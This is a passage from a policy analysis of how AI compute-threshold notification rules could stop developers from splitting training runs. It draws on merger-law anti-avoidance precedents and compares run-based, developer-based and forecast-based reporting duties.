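*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a stronger rule, under which a developer would need a regulator's authorisation before any training run planned to exceed a large compute threshold. The application would include model details, a training timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and proof of safety and security measures.

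A licence would make detection easier if cloud companies had to see it before renting out enough chips for a frontier run. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could refuse customers without one. For rented chips, the regulator would then no longer have to reconstruct what happened from billing records. A developer with its own data centre could still train without applying. *Certified Safe* also calls for better tracking of compute and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

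A licence requirement that covers only runs above the threshold wouldn't reveal a project split into smaller runs. Lawmakers could also require developers to file a simple notice, without having to seek permission, for any run above a fifth of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the filing requirement would start at 2 × 10^25, so each of the four affiliates in the first example would have to file for its run of 3 × 10^25. Each filing should name the developer's parent company and the checkpoint that the run starts from, so that officials can connect runs that belong to the same project.

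### Penalties and enforcement in the EU

Once the European Commission designates a model that its provider did not report, the provider has the same safety duties as one that gave notice. Staying silent therefore only delays these duties, but the delay may last until after training, when officials can no longer examine the run in advance.

The provider also risks a fine, which since August 2026 can be up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €300 million.

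The maximum fine is a much weaker deterrent for a well-funded start-up with few sales. It could spend up to $100 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP and face a fine of no more than €15 million. Losing access to the European market would probably matter more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

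The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these inquiries, as described, concerned a failure to notify.

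The Commission could use the same power to find runs that providers have split. For example, it could ask a provider to list the training runs behind a model, the checkpoint each one started from, and the companies that carried them out. According to Mondaq, providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. A provider that had lawfully arranged its training to stay below the threshold would then have to disclose the arrangement or risk a fine for concealing it.

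## Clauses that add runs together and disregard avoidance

A regulator that discovers several related training runs still needs a legal basis for treating them as one. Merger law has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. Companies must notify the authorities before completing a large acquisition, which gives them a reason to divide a deal into smaller ones or price it just below the notification threshold. American and EU merger law therefore contain clauses that add related deals together or disregard how the parties arranged them. Lawmakers could adapt these clauses for AI training.

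Suppose a rule has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and one parent company owns two affiliates, North and South. North starts training runs on 1 January and 1 June, and South on 15 March and 15 August. Each run uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, takes about 43 days, and continues from the last checkpoint of the run before it. By late September, the group has a model trained with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although each run used less than a third of the threshold and neither affiliate used more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

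### Looking at the substance of the work

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions, then wait before completing them. Under the FTC's anti-avoidance clause, *§ 801.90* (2010), officials must disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act's requirements, and must apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

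One of the rule's examples closely resembles a split training run. A company agrees to sell a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate corporation, to a single buyer. The parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million threshold, which the FTC adjusts over time. The ordinary counting rules don't add the sales together, because the seller no longer owns one group of stores when it sells the next. The FTC would still treat the contracts as one sale worth $60 million, because their apparent purpose is to avoid the Act.

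An illustrative clause for training could read:

> If a developer divides or arranges training to avoid the duty to notify, the authority must disregard the division or arrangement and apply this law to the substance of the training.

If the parent company planned all four runs in December and divided them to avoid giving notice, this clause would count them as one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The group should then have given notice before 1 January.

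The clause would not affect a developer that actually stays below the threshold. FTC staff explained in 2019 that parties who intend to avoid review commit no violation if their deal is too small to report in substance as well as in form. The law firm article *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (HSF Kramer, 2026) makes the same point about companies that deliberately price a deal just under the limit. By the same reasoning, if the group cancelled its fourth run and stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would owe no notice, even if its emails showed that it had cancelled the run to avoid giving notice.

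An anti-avoidance clause is also a poor way to fix a gap in the counting rules. In December 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired many of Groq's key employees. The companies didn't file under the HSR Act, because the FTC has long taken the view that a nonexclusive licence is not an asset. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that the deal might be a device to avoid filing. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, arguing that the deal had economic substance and that Groq stayed in business and could still license its technology to others. The firm adds that the agencies could change the counting rules instead, as they did for some pharmaceutical licences in 2013.

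Distillation raises the same difficulty. If a rule's accounting method leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model, a developer can argue that the student's training is below the threshold in substance as well as in form. Lawmakers who want the teacher's compute to count should include it in the accounting method rather than rely on a general clause.

### Asking why the developer divided the work

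In 2020, FTC staff said they judge purpose by asking whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they hadn't had to file and wait. A legitimate business reason is no defence if the benefit the parties wanted came from avoiding or delaying the filing.

In 2016, the electronics company Toshiba was in financial difficulty and needed to record the sale of its medical subsidiary before its financial year ended on 31 March, but merger reviews would have taken longer. Toshiba sold the subsidiary's voting shares to a specially created company for $900. At the same time, Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take control later. Formally, neither purchase required a filing. Canon exercised its options that December, after filing and receiving clearance.

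The government alleged that Canon had in substance bought the subsidiary in March. The two companies agreed to pay $2.5 million each, according to the FTC's *Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019). FTC staff accepted that Toshiba's wish for quick payment may have been legitimate, but said the benefit came directly from delaying the filing. By contrast, they said, a structure that saves tax for reasons unconnected to filing would not be an avoidance device.

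A training rule could define purpose in the same way:

> A developer acts for the purpose of avoiding the duty to notify if it would not have divided the training this way without that duty or an obligation that follows from notice.

If North and South could rent chips only in blocks of six weeks, they would have divided the work anyway. If the parent divided the work to avoid a waiting period that would delay its product launch, that would be avoidance, even though launching on time is a sensible commercial aim. The words "an obligation that follows from notice" cover a developer that doesn't mind filing a form but wants to escape the safety duties that come with it.

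#### What proof of purpose looks like

The most recent American case shows how much evidence a regulator may need. In July 2024 the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis Medtech for $115 million, plus future payments with a stated value of about $1.8 million, which put the total below the $119.5 million filing threshold. Less than three weeks later, Edwards invested $25 million in Genesis itself.

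According to the FTC's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing, Genesis valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and would not accept an offer below the threshold. The government alleged that the companies used the $25 million investment to make up the difference. The government needed to attribute just over $2.7 million of the investment, or about 11%, to the purchase to take the price past the threshold.

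Much of the evidence came from emails. Weil's *Mind the Threshold*, another law firm's account, reports that JC Medical sent the terms of the purchase and the investment in one message. Edwards also told another company that it would not file because the deal was "below the threshold! Intentional". Edwards and Genesis deny wrongdoing but agreed in July 2026 to pay a combined $12 million, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever for failing to make an HSR filing.

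Few regulators can count on finding an email like that. HSF Kramer describes enforcement of the American clause as sporadic and says most people would agree that the past cases weren't borderline. Training also leaves less evidence than an acquisition. Edwards and Genesis had to negotiate with each other, so they put their reasons in writing. North and South take instructions from the same parent, which might never write down why it divided the work.

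Lawmakers could deal with this by using a rebuttable presumption, which means the authority assumes a fact unless the developer disproves it:

> The authority shall presume that training runs by affiliated companies form one run if the runs contribute to the same model and start within 12 months of each other. The developer may rebut this presumption with records, made at the time, that show an independent reason for dividing the training.

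The presumption would apply to all four runs, and the parent would have to explain them. It could cite the chip supplier's original offer of six-week leases. Evidence from an outside company is better than an internal memo, because a developer that knows about the presumption can write a suitable memo in advance.

### Adding up work over two years

EU merger law has a simpler clause that doesn't depend on purpose. Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats two or more transactions between the same two parties within two years as one when officials calculate turnover, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*. A buyer that acquires a business from one seller in three parts over 20 months has to add the parts together, even if it had a good reason for each purchase.

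For successive training of one model, lawmakers don't need a time limit. A cumulative clause such as SB 53's includes earlier training regardless of its age. A look-back period is more useful for branches that a developer might later merge, because without one the developer would have to add up every related model it had ever trained. An illustrative clause could read:

> Before starting a run, a developer shall add to it all training from the previous 24 months in the same model lineage, including separate branches, whether or not the developer has combined them.

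South's run in August would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the group would have to give notice before starting it. The authority would need only the dates and checkpoints of the runs. But if the group hadn't planned this fourth run earlier, the notice would arrive after the group had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters of the total.

The length of the period can also determine whether a developer has to notify. A six-month period ending on 15 August would start on 15 February. North's first run ended on about 13 February, so the total would be only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the group wouldn't have to notify. The first run falls outside the period only because the group left gaps of about a month between runs. To get the same result under a two-year period, it would need gaps of about seven months, which would delay the finished model by about 18 months. By then, at the pace of algorithmic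 progress cited earlier, a developer could match a two-year-old run with about a sixth of its compute, so reusing the old checkpoint would no longer save much compute.

#### Whether the runs depend on each other

EU law can also treat several deals as one if they are interdependent. The Court of Justice confirmed this test in an appeal involving energy companies. According to the law firm Willkie, deals are interdependent if none of them would go ahead without the others. The Global Legal Post adds that the strongest evidence of this is a set of contracts conditional on each other, and that the same company must ultimately gain control.

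This test would work badly for successive training runs. South's last run could not have happened without the earlier checkpoints, but North's first run might well have gone ahead on its own, because it produced a usable model. The four runs would then fail the test. The test suits parallel branches better if each is of little use until the developer merges them. A training rule should test whether a later run builds on an earlier one, without requiring the earlier run to depend on the later one.

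### Companies under common control

A look-back clause that refers only to "a developer" lets North and South count their runs separately. The HSR Act avoids this by treating a company and its affiliates as a single "person" and adding their holdings together, although some investors found a way around that rule in the late 1980s.

The investors wanted to buy more than $15 million worth of a company's shares, the threshold at the time, without alerting the company. As HSF Kramer describes, an investment bank bought some of the shares for them. The investors had a right to buy those shares from the bank later, and the bank had a right to make them do so. The bank was not part of the same "person" as the investors, so on a literal reading nobody had to add the purchases together. The government argued that the bank was the investors' agent, and the investors settled.

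In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million worth of shares in Koppers, an American company, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner held 50%, so the partnership had no parent company under the HSR rules, and it bought more Koppers shares without filing. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares under agreements it had negotiated beforehand. In 1992 it agreed to pay a $760,000 penalty.

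A training rule should therefore cover affiliates as well as outsiders who train a model for the developer to take over:

> A developer's training includes training by its parent, its subsidiaries and any company with the same parent. It also includes training by anyone else who has agreed to transfer the resulting model to the developer or to give it an option to acquire the model.

North and South share a parent, so each would have to count all four runs. If South were an unrelated start-up, its runs would count towards North's total only if North had agreed to take over South's models or held an option to do so. Even without an agreement or option, if the accounting rules included inherited compute, the authority could add South's earlier compute to the lineage once North continued training from South's checkpoint.

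### Choosing a date that officials can check

American and EU merger law both require notice before the parties complete a reportable deal. In the EU, companies can notify as soon as they have a good-faith intention to reach an agreement, according to Global Competition Review's *EU Merger control Overview*, which gives a letter of intent as an example. Officials can check a signed, dated letter more easily than they can check what a company intended.

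The training equivalents are an approved budget or a reservation of chips. EU merger law allows notice at this early point, but a training rule could require it:

> A developer must give notice within 14 days of approving a plan, budget or chip reservation for training that would exceed 10^26 FLOP in total. It must not start the run that would take the total past 10^26 FLOP until 30 days after giving notice.

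If the parent approved all four runs in one plan on 1 December, notice would be due by 15 December. If it didn't approve the fourth run until July, it would have to give notice by 16 July at the latest to start on 15 August. The combined result of the clauses depends on what officials can prove:

| Clause | What officials must establish | Notice due | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance and purpose | One plan, which the group divided to avoid notice | Before 1 January | None |
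| Two-year look-back with common control | Dates, checkpoints and a shared parent | Before 15 August | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Notice on approval | A dated plan for all four runs | 15 December | None |
| 30-day waiting period, with no earlier plan | The expected total after the fourth run | 16 July | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |

In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug company Novo Nordisk in a letter that companies can't divide an acquisition into steps and file under the HSR Act only at the end, after the potential harm has occurred. Novo Nordisk had offered to buy Metsera, a developer of obesity drugs, and would have paid $6 billion before filing. BioPharma Dive reported that Novo Nordisk would have received half of Metsera's shares for this upfront payment whether or not the deal closed. Pfizer bought Metsera instead, so no court ruled on the structure.

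A developer that trains several branches and notifies regulators only before merging them would be doing something similar. But a developer that hadn't planned to cross the threshold should be able to stop, give notice and continue. HSF Kramer considers a similar approach acceptable in merger law, where a buyer may acquire shares up to the threshold and then pause until it has filed and received clearance. The group's model was below the threshold until the fourth run, so officials lose little by hearing about it in July, unless the group had already decided in December to cross the threshold.

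### Protecting ordinary research and open models

Clauses this broad would also cover work that never produces a model above the threshold. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and four of its teams each use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt it for a different product. Each finished model totals 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the look-back clause would add all four branches to the shared base, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The company would then have to notify the authority about four models that are each below the threshold.

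A safe harbour is a provision that exempts activity meeting stated conditions. Lawmakers could borrow the 15% limit that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning:

> A developer need not add together the compute used to train different branches of a publicly available model if each branch adds less than 15% to that model's training compute and the developer keeps the branches separate.

Each team in the example adds about 6%, so the company would be exempt, but it would have to give notice before merging the branches. The safe harbour wouldn't help North and South, because their model isn't publicly available and even their last run adds a third to the compute already used.

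Safe harbours can become avoidance routes. For some deals, the HSR Act applies only if the companies involved are large enough. In 2003 FTC staff advised that paying a special dividend to a company's owners before a sale would never count as an avoidance device, even if it left the company too small for the Act to apply. They withdrew that advice in 2020 because they had concluded that some payouts involve more than distributing spare cash, which made a fixed rule inappropriate.

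The 15% safe harbour has a similar weakness. A developer could train several branches at 14% each, then train a new model on their outputs and claim that it had kept the branches separate. The authority would need the power to change the safe harbour's conditions for future runs. Merger officials are still working on a comparable problem. In March 2026, the American agencies asked for comments on which safe harbours should apply to merger filings, according to Mayer Brown's *Substance Over Form* (2026).

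### Making the duty predictable

A company should be able to tell whether a law applies to it before it faces a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) gives this reason for defining precisely what a merger notice must contain, since companies that fail to notify risk a penalty. HSF Kramer calls the line between legitimate structuring and avoidance "necessarily imprecise". In the United States, a developer could argue that a vague penalty clause violates its right to due process.

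Lawmakers can reduce the problem by using dates, checkpoints and ownership to decide whether a developer has to notify, and considering purpose only when setting the penalty for failing to. If North honestly didn't know about one of South's runs, it would still have to file late, but its penalty might be small. If the parent divided the work to avoid notifying, it would pay much more. A developer accused of deliberate avoidance would also find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the duty.

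The penalty should be large enough to deter avoidance. Canon and Toshiba paid penalties of less than 0.1% of the price of their deal, while the Edwards and Genesis penalty was almost 9% of the $140 million in the main payment and investment combined. The proposed judgment against Edwards also requires it to notify the FTC of certain acquisitions for five years, even those below the normal threshold. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer that had split its training to report every run above, say, 10^25 FLOP for a fixed period.

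An agency also needs clear authority to adopt such rules. In February 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's expanded merger form, partly because the agencies had exceeded their authority, Mayer Brown reports. Developers could challenge aggregation rules that an agency adopted on its own on the same ground, so the legislature should put at least the main ones in the statute.

#### Asking the regulator in advance

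Developers could also ask for an advance ruling, a decision on whether the duty applies to their plans. The International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021) explains that merging companies can ask the European Commission whether it has jurisdiction, and that the Commission may confirm whether it does. FTC staff refuse to advise on whether the anti-avoidance clause applies to a particular deal, because the answer depends heavily on facts the parties know best.

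The difference suggests which questions an AI regulator should agree to answer. The regulator could tell the group whether South's branch counts towards North's total, since that depends on checkpoints and ownership. It would be much less able to certify that the group didn't intend to avoid notice. Any ruling should apply only to the facts in the request, and the regulator should have to answer within a few weeks.

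A request for an advance ruling would also give the regulator much of the information it wants from a notice. To ask whether four planned runs count as one, the group would have to describe the runs' size, timing and relationship. A developer that wanted to keep its plans secret wouldn't ask, so most requests would come from cautious companies with unusual projects.

### Where training differs from mergers

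Merger officials can add $115 million to $25 million and know that the seller received $140 million. They may disagree about how much of it paid for a particular business, as in the Edwards case, but a dollar from one transaction is worth the same as a dollar from another. An authority can add up FLOP in the same way, but the total is a less reliable guide to capability, because two branches trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each don't necessarily combine into a model as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^25.

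The compute savings from distillation and model expansion are even harder to attribute, because estimates vary widely. If an authority judged the "substance" of a run by its contribution to the final model's abilities, a developer could dispute every estimate. The authority would be safer combining the runs and counting the operations that the accounting rules include.

Some of a model's ability also comes from computation after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can often save about 99% of training compute, within certain limits, if the model uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to answer. In principle, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26. Clauses that add training runs together would not cover this, because the developer has no other runs to add.

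American merger authorities can also investigate and challenge an acquisition that the parties never had to report, although undoing a completed deal is difficult. The European Commission can similarly designate AI models below its threshold, but other AI regulators may lack such a power. Without it, a country would depend much more heavily on its aggregation rules and would have a stronger reason to write them broadly.

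## Notification by developer instead of by training run

Officials applying an aggregation rule must work out which training runs contribute to the same model and which companies to count together. A law could avoid much of this work with a developer-level trigger, which depends on a company's size or spending rather than on any single run. A company above the limit would have to report on all its frontier work, however it divided that work into runs.

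In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulating developers should be the main approach to frontier AI. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's own processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs rarely become riskier after they leave the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate them one product at a time.

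### The case against model-based triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is becoming a poor proxy for risk, though they don't object to the law using a proxy. Their main example is o1, released by OpenAI in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, whereas many people had expected the next frontier model to be far larger than GPT-4. o1's results improved when it had more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047.

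They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, for example, lawmakers have to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training.

The hardest case involves automated research. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a design that needs only a third as much compute, then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model that matches an older one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Clauses that add up the compute in a model's lineage wouldn't help, because the new model uses the discovered design but no parameters from an earlier model.

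Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but expect states to answer them differently and developers to exploit the details. The European Commission's Annex A.1, published the same month as their paper, shows that a regulator can write workable rules for the techniques it knows about, but the regulator will have to revise those rules as developers find new techniques.

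They also reject a trigger based on dangerous behaviour, at least for now. If finding such behaviour in a model brought its developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for it.

### Splitting and continued pretraining under a spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

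A company that spends $2 billion a year would meet this test whether it trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or divided the work into four runs. Its duties also wouldn't depend on whether continued pretraining produced a new model. The cost of training an unreleased teacher model would count as research spending, and so would any rent the company paid for chips in another country.

A company could still divide its spending, for example among five subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, as the common control tests in banking do. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

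That is a good answer for subsidiaries, but a developer's recorded spending also depends on accounting choices. If a developer buys $1.5 billion worth of chips and uses them for five years, it could record $1.5 billion in the first year or $300 million in each of the five. A cloud company might also supply computing in exchange for shares, with no cash changing hands. Counting all computing at its market rental price in the year the developer uses it would deal with both cases.

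A spending test does little to cover small companies that modify other developers' models. In the earlier example, company B added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to company A's model and took it past the European threshold, but neither company appeared to owe a notice. B's work would cost less than $3 million if each chip cost $2 an hour and sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Unless A or B qualified as a large developer for other reasons, the spending test would not cover the model either.

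### The company tests compared

California's SB 53 sets a revenue threshold for developers in addition to its compute threshold. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025). Most of the law's obligations apply only to these large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

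Anthropic (2026) proposes a different combination of criteria in its *Advanced AI Framework*, the basis of its draft federal bill. The framework would cover developers that develop models needing more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

The tests give different results for four imaginary developers.

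| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | SB 53's test for large developers | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab with $5 billion in AI revenue, $4 billion in research spending and models above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New lab with no revenue, $1.5 billion in planned spending and a first run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP about to start | Covered | Not covered | Unclear until it has spent $1 billion |
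| Retail group with $20 billion in shop revenue, $300 million in AI spending and one model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small lab with $30 million in revenue, $250 million in AI spending and one model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The retail group meets SB 53's test because the law counts revenue from any source, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. The small lab is still a frontier developer under SB 53 but has lighter duties. Anthropic's criteria also don't mention affiliates, so two sister companies that spent $750 million each might both be exempt. A bill based on the framework should combine affiliates' spending.

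### Why a company test doesn't reveal when a run will start

A company with a research budget of $3 billion might start ten large training runs in a year or none. Officials can therefore use a developer's size to decide which companies to ask about training runs, but not to decide when to ask.

The duties Anthropic would attach to its test don't supply the date. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and a system card (a public account of a model's abilities and risks) for major releases. A developer that published a report on 1 January could start a 145-day run on 10 January and finish it on 4 June, before the next report was due. Even that report might not mention the new model if the developer hadn't started using it.

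Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse any particular set of duties, but one of their examples comes closer. Developers would make regular disclosures and, between them, disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. This could include starting a large training run. But a developer could argue that it won't know how much a run has improved the model until the run is over. The law could prevent this dispute by specifying an amount of compute, though that would bring back some of the accounting that a company test was supposed to avoid.

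### A regular forecast of training compute

If developers had a standing duty to file forecasts, officials would know the planned dates of training runs. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would similarly require developers to report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated AI research.

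The same schedule could work for training. Unlike the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, these filings would come from every large developer, including those with no run above the threshold. Each filing could contain:

- the total training compute the developer used in the last quarter and expects to use in the next two
- the chips it owns or has reserved, with their locations and dates
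- every planned run that would use more than 10^25 FLOP or take a model's cumulative compute past 10^26, with its start date, starting checkpoint and authorised maximum
- any extension it is considering, and when it expects to decide

#### A filing for April to June

Suppose a developer files on 1 April. It has 40,000 chips in Texas and 20,000 in Norway, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over the 91 days of the quarter, their capacity is:

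60,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 91 × 86,400 ≈ 1.89 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer plans to continue pretraining model A, which has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP so far. It has approved another 4 × 10^25 and may add 3 × 10^25 more if early tests go well. The filing accounts for the quarter like this:

| Planned use | Without the extension (FLOP) | With the extension (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of model A | 4.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
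| Reinforcement learning for model B | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Small experiments | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| **All training** | **7.5 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** |
| Serving customers | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Not yet allocated | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

Training of model A will start on 1 May on the Texas chips, which perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day. The approved work will end around 30 May and bring the model's total to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer will decide on 20 May whether to go ahead with the extension. If it does, the total will pass 10^26 FLOP around 6 June and reach 1.2 × 10^26 around 20 June.

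Because the filing lists the extension, officials learn about the possible crossing more than nine weeks in advance. If the developer had to notify them only after deciding on the extension, and had two weeks to do so, the notice could arrive on 3 June, when the model's total would be about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A quarterly report that left out undecided plans would not warn them any sooner, because the next one would be due on 1 July, after the training had finished.

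Officials should also look at the unallocated compute. Even with the extension, the developer has 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to spare, more than twice the European threshold, so it should have to update the filing before starting any large run that the filing doesn't list. It should also have to report any decision on an extension within a week. In the example, the developer would have to confirm the extension by 27 May, ten days before the model passes 10^26 FLOP.

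Regular filings would also make it harder for a developer to split training without telling the regulator. If the duty to notify applies to individual runs, a developer that keeps every run below the threshold can lawfully file nothing. With regular filings, a developer that split training into four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to list each run and the checkpoint it started from, or file a false statement.

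The chip reservations would remain useful even if pretraining became less important. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the race to scale up pretraining made AI development relatively transparent, because regulators could track the chips and energy it required. Large-scale reinforcement learning also needs chips, and the filing would include them whichever kind of training the developer chose.

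### Developers that a company test can miss

A test based on last year's revenue is slow to cover new companies. If a lab opens in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year, it won't become a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028, unless its affiliates' 2026 revenue qualifies it sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the lab earlier because it includes planned spending. But officials might then have to prove what the lab planned to spend, which is no easier than proving that it planned a training run.

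An established developer could also move a research team into a new company and keep a minority stake. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates under SB 53 could include major investors, so the developer's revenue might still count toward the new company's. Lawmakers could avoid this uncertainty by requiring any company that takes over a large developer's staff, chips or checkpoints to keep filing for two years.

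Joint ventures are a loophole only if the partners keep the work in separate companies. If two companies each put $600 million into a jointly owned lab, the lab spends $1.2 billion and meets the $1 billion test itself. If each company instead spends $600 million in-house and they exchange checkpoints, neither meets it. The law could count all spending on a shared model towards each partner's total.

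A state-backed lab may be funded by grants and have no revenue, so SB 53's revenue test for large developers could exclude it however much it spent. A spending test would include it if the law counted any chips and electricity the state supplied for free at their market price. However, if the lab is abroad and has no local customers, the authority may have no way to make it file.

#### Small developers of capable models

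The most serious gap is for developers that spend well under $1 billion a year. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A company that spent just under $1 billion a year, all of it on rented chips, could use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP for training each year without meeting the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They think company-based rules would then still be necessary but not sufficient, and they say they have no very good answer for developers the rules don't cover.

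Lawmakers could reduce the gap by also requiring notification from any AI developer with enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in a year, or about 8,000 chips at the speed assumed above. This requirement would cover the small lab in the earlier table if the lab reserved that many chips, but not a developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model with far less compute.

### Secrecy and the number of filings

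A quarterly forecast is more commercially sensitive than a notice about one run, because it shows how a developer divides its computing between products. Under ARI's plan, the government would keep filings confidential and publish only an annual report with combined figures. Combined figures can still reveal a developer's plans when there are few developers. If only two filed and the report gave their total planned compute, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Officials could limit this risk by publishing broad ranges after the runs had ended.

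Theft is another risk, since one office would hold the training schedules and chip locations of every leading developer. The authority could limit the damage by not collecting details of model design, which it doesn't need in order to add up compute.

Regulators should be able to handle the number of filings. Ten developers would submit 40 quarterly filings a year, and two updates per quarter from each would bring the total to 120 documents. In mid-2026, the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These people have many other duties, but reading a few short forms a week would take little time. Checking the forms against cloud records would take far longer, so officials would probably have to check only a sample.

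### Powers that don't depend on a number

A regulator also needs a way to deal with important models and developers that fall below every threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a highly capable model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. Article 51 lets it do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, according to the text in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

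The panel has 60 independent experts, and its work includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Designation works well for a model like o1-mini, whose abilities are greater than its training compute suggests. It is less useful for advance notice, because the experts need evidence about the model's capabilities or impact, and little such evidence exists before training.

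A power to designate developers would suit advance notice better. The authority could order a company to begin quarterly filings if, for example, it had reserved many chips or its last model had performed unexpectedly well, even if it had never trained anything above the threshold. The law could limit this power by requiring written reasons, capping each order at a year and allowing an appeal.

### Revising the thresholds

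Compute thresholds go out of date, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower them. Erben and colleagues explain that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Two reasons to raise it are that society may adapt to a given capability and that officials can examine only so many models.

On balance, they advise raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the present figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't present systemic risks. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, and suggest that it could follow the frontier automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

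A threshold that follows the frontier would rise quickly. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the threshold rose 4.5-fold in a year, and better algorithms made each operation worth about 2.5 times as much, a model at the new threshold would have about 11 times the effective compute of one at the old threshold. Such a threshold is reasonable if officials want to follow only the leading models, but it is poorly suited to warning them about any model with dangerous abilities, because the models it exempts would become more capable each year.

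A moving threshold could also change after a developer approves a run but before the run launches. The law should therefore apply the threshold in force on the day of approval.

#### What happened to the advice

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments that September about an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

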